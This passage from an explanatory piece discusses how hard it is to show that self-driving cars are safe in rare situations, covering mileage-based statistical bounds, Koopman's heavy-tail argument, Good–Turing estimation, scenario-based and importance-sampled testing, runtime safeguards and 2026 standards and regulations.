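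Another assumption is that the software stays the same. If a developer released a new version every six weeks, a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet the boat about 120 times per version, enough to exclude only failure rates above 2.5%. Some of the evidence from earlier versions still applies, because much of a new version behaves like the old one and engineers can replay recorded encounters on it in simulation. But not all of it does, because a new release can introduce faults, as one of Waymo's did with school buses.

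Someone also has to notice the failures. If a car never detects the boat but the pickup happens to stop in time, the log may show no sign of a problem.

### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

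That is the least demanding of their calculations. They also worked out the mileage needed to measure a rate to within 20%, and the mileage needed to show that a rate is 20% better than the human rate. The last calculation allows for a 20% chance of missing a real improvement of that size.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
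| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote this, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have now driven 200 million, more than any figure in the columns for injuries and crashes. Mileage is therefore no longer the main obstacle to comparing their average rates of ordinary crashes and injuries with those of human drivers, but researchers still have to decide which contacts count as crashes and account for the streets where the cars drive.

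It is still unclear whether self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Even with no deaths, 200 million miles would exclude only rates above 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate. A fleet covering 20 million miles a week could drive 11 billion miles in about ten and a half years, but its software would change many times in that period. The human death rate also changes, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. The title of Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is therefore fair for deaths but too strong for ordinary crashes.

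Mileage is also much less useful for estimating reliability in rare situations than for estimating averages. All 200 million miles contribute to an estimate of the overall crash rate, but only the 20 encounters in the table's last row contribute to an estimate for boats on snow.

### Koopman's heavy tail of surprises

Even though developers fix the failures they find, a system may not become safe long before anyone can prove that it is. Koopman (2018) uses two examples to explain why in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In both, a fleet drives a billion test miles and at first meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

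Suppose a test fleet drives a billion miles. If there are 100 types of unsafe surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the fleet meets each type about ten times, and engineers might fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the fleet meets only about 1% of them. After engineers fix all of those, the fleet still meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles on average, compared with every 1 million miles before the fixes.

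The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each fix helps with only one type. Suppose the 100,000 types fall into 2,000 families of 50, and fixing any member fixes the whole family. Fixing the fleet's thousand surprises would then fix about 39% of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise to 1.65 million miles. Li Auto's experiment with new combinations suggests that some learning spreads this way. The strength of Koopman's argument therefore depends on how far training carries over, which probably varies a lot from one surprise to the next.

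Koopman has since added that training on a known failure may not fix it. He speculates that this is partly because engineers find it hard to work out which data would change an end-to-end model's unwanted behaviour. His example is the Austin school district's attempt to help Waymo collect data on school buses, but it only weakly supports his explanation because Waymo may not have trained on the data before the next violations. He also expects developers to need at least a decade to deal with enough rare events, if they can do it at all, though the two examples alone can't establish this.

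### Estimating what nobody has seen

The fleets in Koopman's two examples start with the same rate of surprises, but differ in how often those surprises repeat. Almost every surprise in the log is a repeat when there are 100 types, while about 99% are the only one of their type when there are 100,000.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this kind of observation into an estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

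probability that the next surprise is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

The share of the next surprises that will be of new types is about N₁/N, where N is the number of surprises in the log and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If a developer has logged 1,000 surprises and 400 of them are of types seen only once, about 40% of the next surprises will be of new types. This is because any of the 1,000 could just as easily have come last, and the last one would have been new when it arrived only if it was one of the 400.

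This limits how much fixing logged failures can improve reliability. If surprises occur once in a million miles and engineers permanently fix every type recorded in the log, new types will still occur about once in 2.5 million miles.

A related formula estimates how many new types the next 1,000 surprises will bring. The question goes back to the biologist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and wondered how many new species another two years would yield. The estimate is

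new types ≈ N₁ − N₂ + N₃ − N₄ + …

where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice, and so on. If 400 types appeared once, 120 twice, 50 three times and 25 four times, and the few remaining types made little difference, the developer should expect about 300 new types. New types would make up 40% of surprises at first and fewer as the log grew.

These estimates don't require assumptions about the shape of the tail, but they do depend on how engineers define a type. The boat counts as new only if they give it its own category instead of filing it under "vehicle with trailer". The estimates are also valid only if future driving resembles past driving, so engineers can't use a log from Phoenix to estimate how many surprises a winter in Boston would bring. They leave out surprises that no one noticed, and they don't distinguish harmless new types from deadly ones.

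In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) ask how much data a developer needs before it can call its list of traffic scenario categories complete. They use a neural network to sort motorway recordings into categories, so that the list doesn't depend entirely on labels that experts chose beforehand. They then simulate how many recordings it takes to find every category at least once, as in the coupon collector's problem.

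Suppose traffic situations fall into 100 equally common categories. About 300 recordings give a 95% chance of including any particular category (the 3/n rule again), but a 95% chance of including all 100 requires about 760. Finer categories describe traffic better but need more data. To allow for situations not in the recordings, Roßberg and colleagues add one imaginary category and choose how common it is. The amount of data needed depends on that choice, and nobody knows how common the most dangerous missing category is.

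### Testing against a list of scenarios

Scenario-based testing uses a list of scenarios that a car should handle, instead of counting the miles it drives. Engineers give each scenario a range of speeds, distances and conditions, then run versions of it in simulation or on a track. Experts can list scenarios that no fleet has recorded, but *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) warns that such scenarios may not resemble real traffic. Scenarios that software extracts from recordings are realistic, but they can include only what the recordings contain. In 2019 Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, proposed a combined scheme with one part for the scenarios behind the most common crashes, one for everyday driving skills and one for difficult corner cases.

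To turn the results into a crash rate, a developer can add up the contributions of all the scenarios:

crash rate = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + u

Each f is how many times per mile a car meets a listed scenario, and each q is the probability of a crash when it does. The last term, u, is the crash rate from everything that isn't on the list. Driving logs provide estimates of f, and tests provide estimates of q, but neither gives u. As Koopman puts it, simulation "only tests things you have thought of". If 40% of a fleet's surprises are of types nobody has logged, u could easily be the largest term, and a perfect score on every test would leave it unchanged.

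A database can also score well on coverage when its recordings are missing details. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness, which it defines as freedom from missing values. For example, a database could include every kind of driveway but lack the paths of some of the vehicles that used them.

Accelerated sampling greatly reduces the amount of simulation needed to test the listed scenarios. In ordinary simulation, most runs are uneventful. With importance sampling, engineers make dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then give each crash a lower weight to compensate.

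Suppose one driver in 1,000 backs out of a driveway without looking, the self-driving car crashes in 2% of those cases, and it never crashes otherwise. In 10,000 ordinary runs, engineers would expect 0.2 crashes, so they would probably see none. If they make half of the simulated drivers fail to look, they would expect about 100 crashes. Careless drivers are now 500 times too common, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The estimate is

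100 × (1/500) / 10,000 = 1 in 50,000

which is the true rate in this example. To get as many crashes from ordinary simulation, engineers would need about five million runs.

Savings in practice may be smaller. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, tested a complete driving system in a motorway scenario 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation would have allowed. Their method had to find the dangerous combinations, whereas the driveway example assumes that engineers already know the one factor that matters.

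The accuracy of the estimate depends on the traffic model. If the model assumes that one driver in 1,000 fails to look, but the real figure is one in 200, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, however many runs the engineers carry out. If the model includes no empty cars with failed handbrakes, the estimate leaves out the crashes they cause, and reweighting can't correct for that.

### Safeguards that still work when the network has learned nothing useful

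A car can avoid hitting a boat trailer without having learned what one is. It can stay away from places where it might meet one, stop for any solid object, or ask a person for help. Koopman's 2018 abstract, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, concluded that self-driving cars will need a way to detect surprises and stay safe while dealing with them. The safeguards below can all fail, in different ways.

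A restricted operational design domain keeps the car out of situations for which its developer hasn't prepared it. If the car never drives in snow, nobody has to show that it recognises reversing lamps on a snowy night. The restriction works best when the limit is easy to check in advance, such as a list of streets. It fails when the car crosses the limit without detecting it, perhaps because a shower turns to sleet halfway through a trip. Koopman gives the example of a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped. A network trained on dry and wet roads might treat it as either, and a rule that bans driving in the rain wouldn't apply. Developers also can't exclude conditions they haven't thought of.

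Redundant sensors help if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one reversing vehicle in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same vehicle one time in a million. But if one in ten of the camera's misses has a cause that also makes the radar miss, both miss about one vehicle in 10,000, a hundred times as many. A thick hedge could cause such shared misses, as could a single network that combines both signals and whose training data included no boats. When the sensors disagree, the developer also has to choose between braking for objects that aren't there and ignoring some that are.

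Koopman's slides also recommend an independent checker, a simple program without machine learning that blocks any path leaving a region it can show to be safe. Engineers can analyse such a program far more thoroughly than a neural network. But the checker depends on perception for its information about obstacles. If perception misses the trailer, the space behind the pickup appears empty, and the checker approves a path through it.

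Slowing down when uncertain reduces both the chance of a crash and its severity. Koopman describes seeing a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowing down because something seemed odd. The dog turned out to be on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see, and he would have hit the leash if he had driven between them. A self-driving car needs a similar way to detect that something is odd, and neither a network's confidence nor an out-of-distribution detector does this reliably. The car could instead slow down past every blind driveway on the map, but drivers behind may then overtake in dangerous places.

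A self-driving car that can't continue safely can stop. That is often right on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a level crossing, in the fast lane of a motorway, or when an empty car is rolling down a drive towards the place where the self-driving car would stop. Stopping can also endanger people elsewhere. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* reports that NHTSA raised concerns with developers in July 2026 about cars getting in the way of emergency crews. The stopped cars also become a hazard when a whole fleet stops at once, as Waymo's cars did during San Francisco's power failure.

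Remote assistance adds the general knowledge of a person. Koopman argues that robotaxis can't yet operate without it except within very narrow limits, and lists four conditions for it to work:

- The car has to recognise that it needs help.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
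- The assistant has to be right, because the car usually can't detect a wrong answer.

The remote assistant's wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in January 2026 was a failure of the last kind. Time limits assistants the most. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, but a hatchback that starts to back out can reach a car's path in three seconds. Assistants can therefore help only when the car has already stopped or can safely wait.

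Staffing is another weakness. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours, about eight assistants are busy on average, and a team of 25 has plenty of spare capacity. If a power failure makes all 1,000 cars call at once, the last one waits 40 minutes. Koopman argues that the industry's reliance on assistants is an admission of defeat on rare events. It could equally be a temporary measure, and companies could settle the question by publishing how often their cars ask for help per mile and how that rate changes over time.

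### What standards and rules require in late 2026

ISO 21448 is the main international standard for preventing harm that occurs even though no part of the car has broken. This kind of safety is called the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The standard divides scenarios into four classes, based on whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the standard's goal as making the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible.

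*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a procedure in which engineers define the operational design domain, look for triggering conditions that could make the system misbehave, build scenarios around them, and test the car against pass-fail criteria. They then judge whether the remaining chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if the distribution of these unknown scenarios has a heavy tail, finding enough of them may cost more than any company can afford, even when all the evidence on known hazards is good. The 2019 version of the standard added monitoring of cars on the road, which can reveal some unknown scenarios after deployment.

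*Autonomous Vehicles and Software Safety Engineering* traces UL 4600, an American standard, to Carnegie Mellon's long experience with self-driving vehicles. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It doesn't set a required test mileage or a pass mark. The developer has to argue that it has dealt with unknown situations adequately, and keep checking after launch that its assumptions hold. This approach suits rare situations because no fixed test can settle whether a vehicle is reliable in them, but a well-organised safety case can still rest on a poor list of scenarios. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry standards more generally for concentrating on identified hazards when driverless cars operate in an open world.

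Neither standard is law in itself. The United Nations has gone further, adopting the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the main text as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* gives the number of a parallel UN Regulation as 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), manufacturers have to:

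- run a safety management system
- test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- write a safety case covering the whole driving task
- monitor the cars after launch and report on them

The January draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold, as Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could include a 3/n bound or a Good–Turing estimate in its safety case, and a regulator would be wise to ask for both. Countries still have to write the global regulation into their own law, and Bennett Jones expects Canada to take years. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

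As of August 2026, the United States had no federal standard for how a self-driving car must drive. The standards from which NHTSA exempted Zoox cover equipment such as wipers, lamps, brakes and glass, not driving decisions. In June 2026 the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating self-driving vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*.

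NHTSA is now working towards performance standards. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how the cars behave on the road. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* describes a $5 million consortium that will spend three years gathering data for these requirements, so NHTSA may not issue final standards before 2029. NHTSA wants the tests to be objective, practicable and repeatable, but engineers can repeat a test only if they already know the scenario. For unknown situations, NHTSA will still depend on crash reports, investigations and recalls, which all begin after something has gone wrong.
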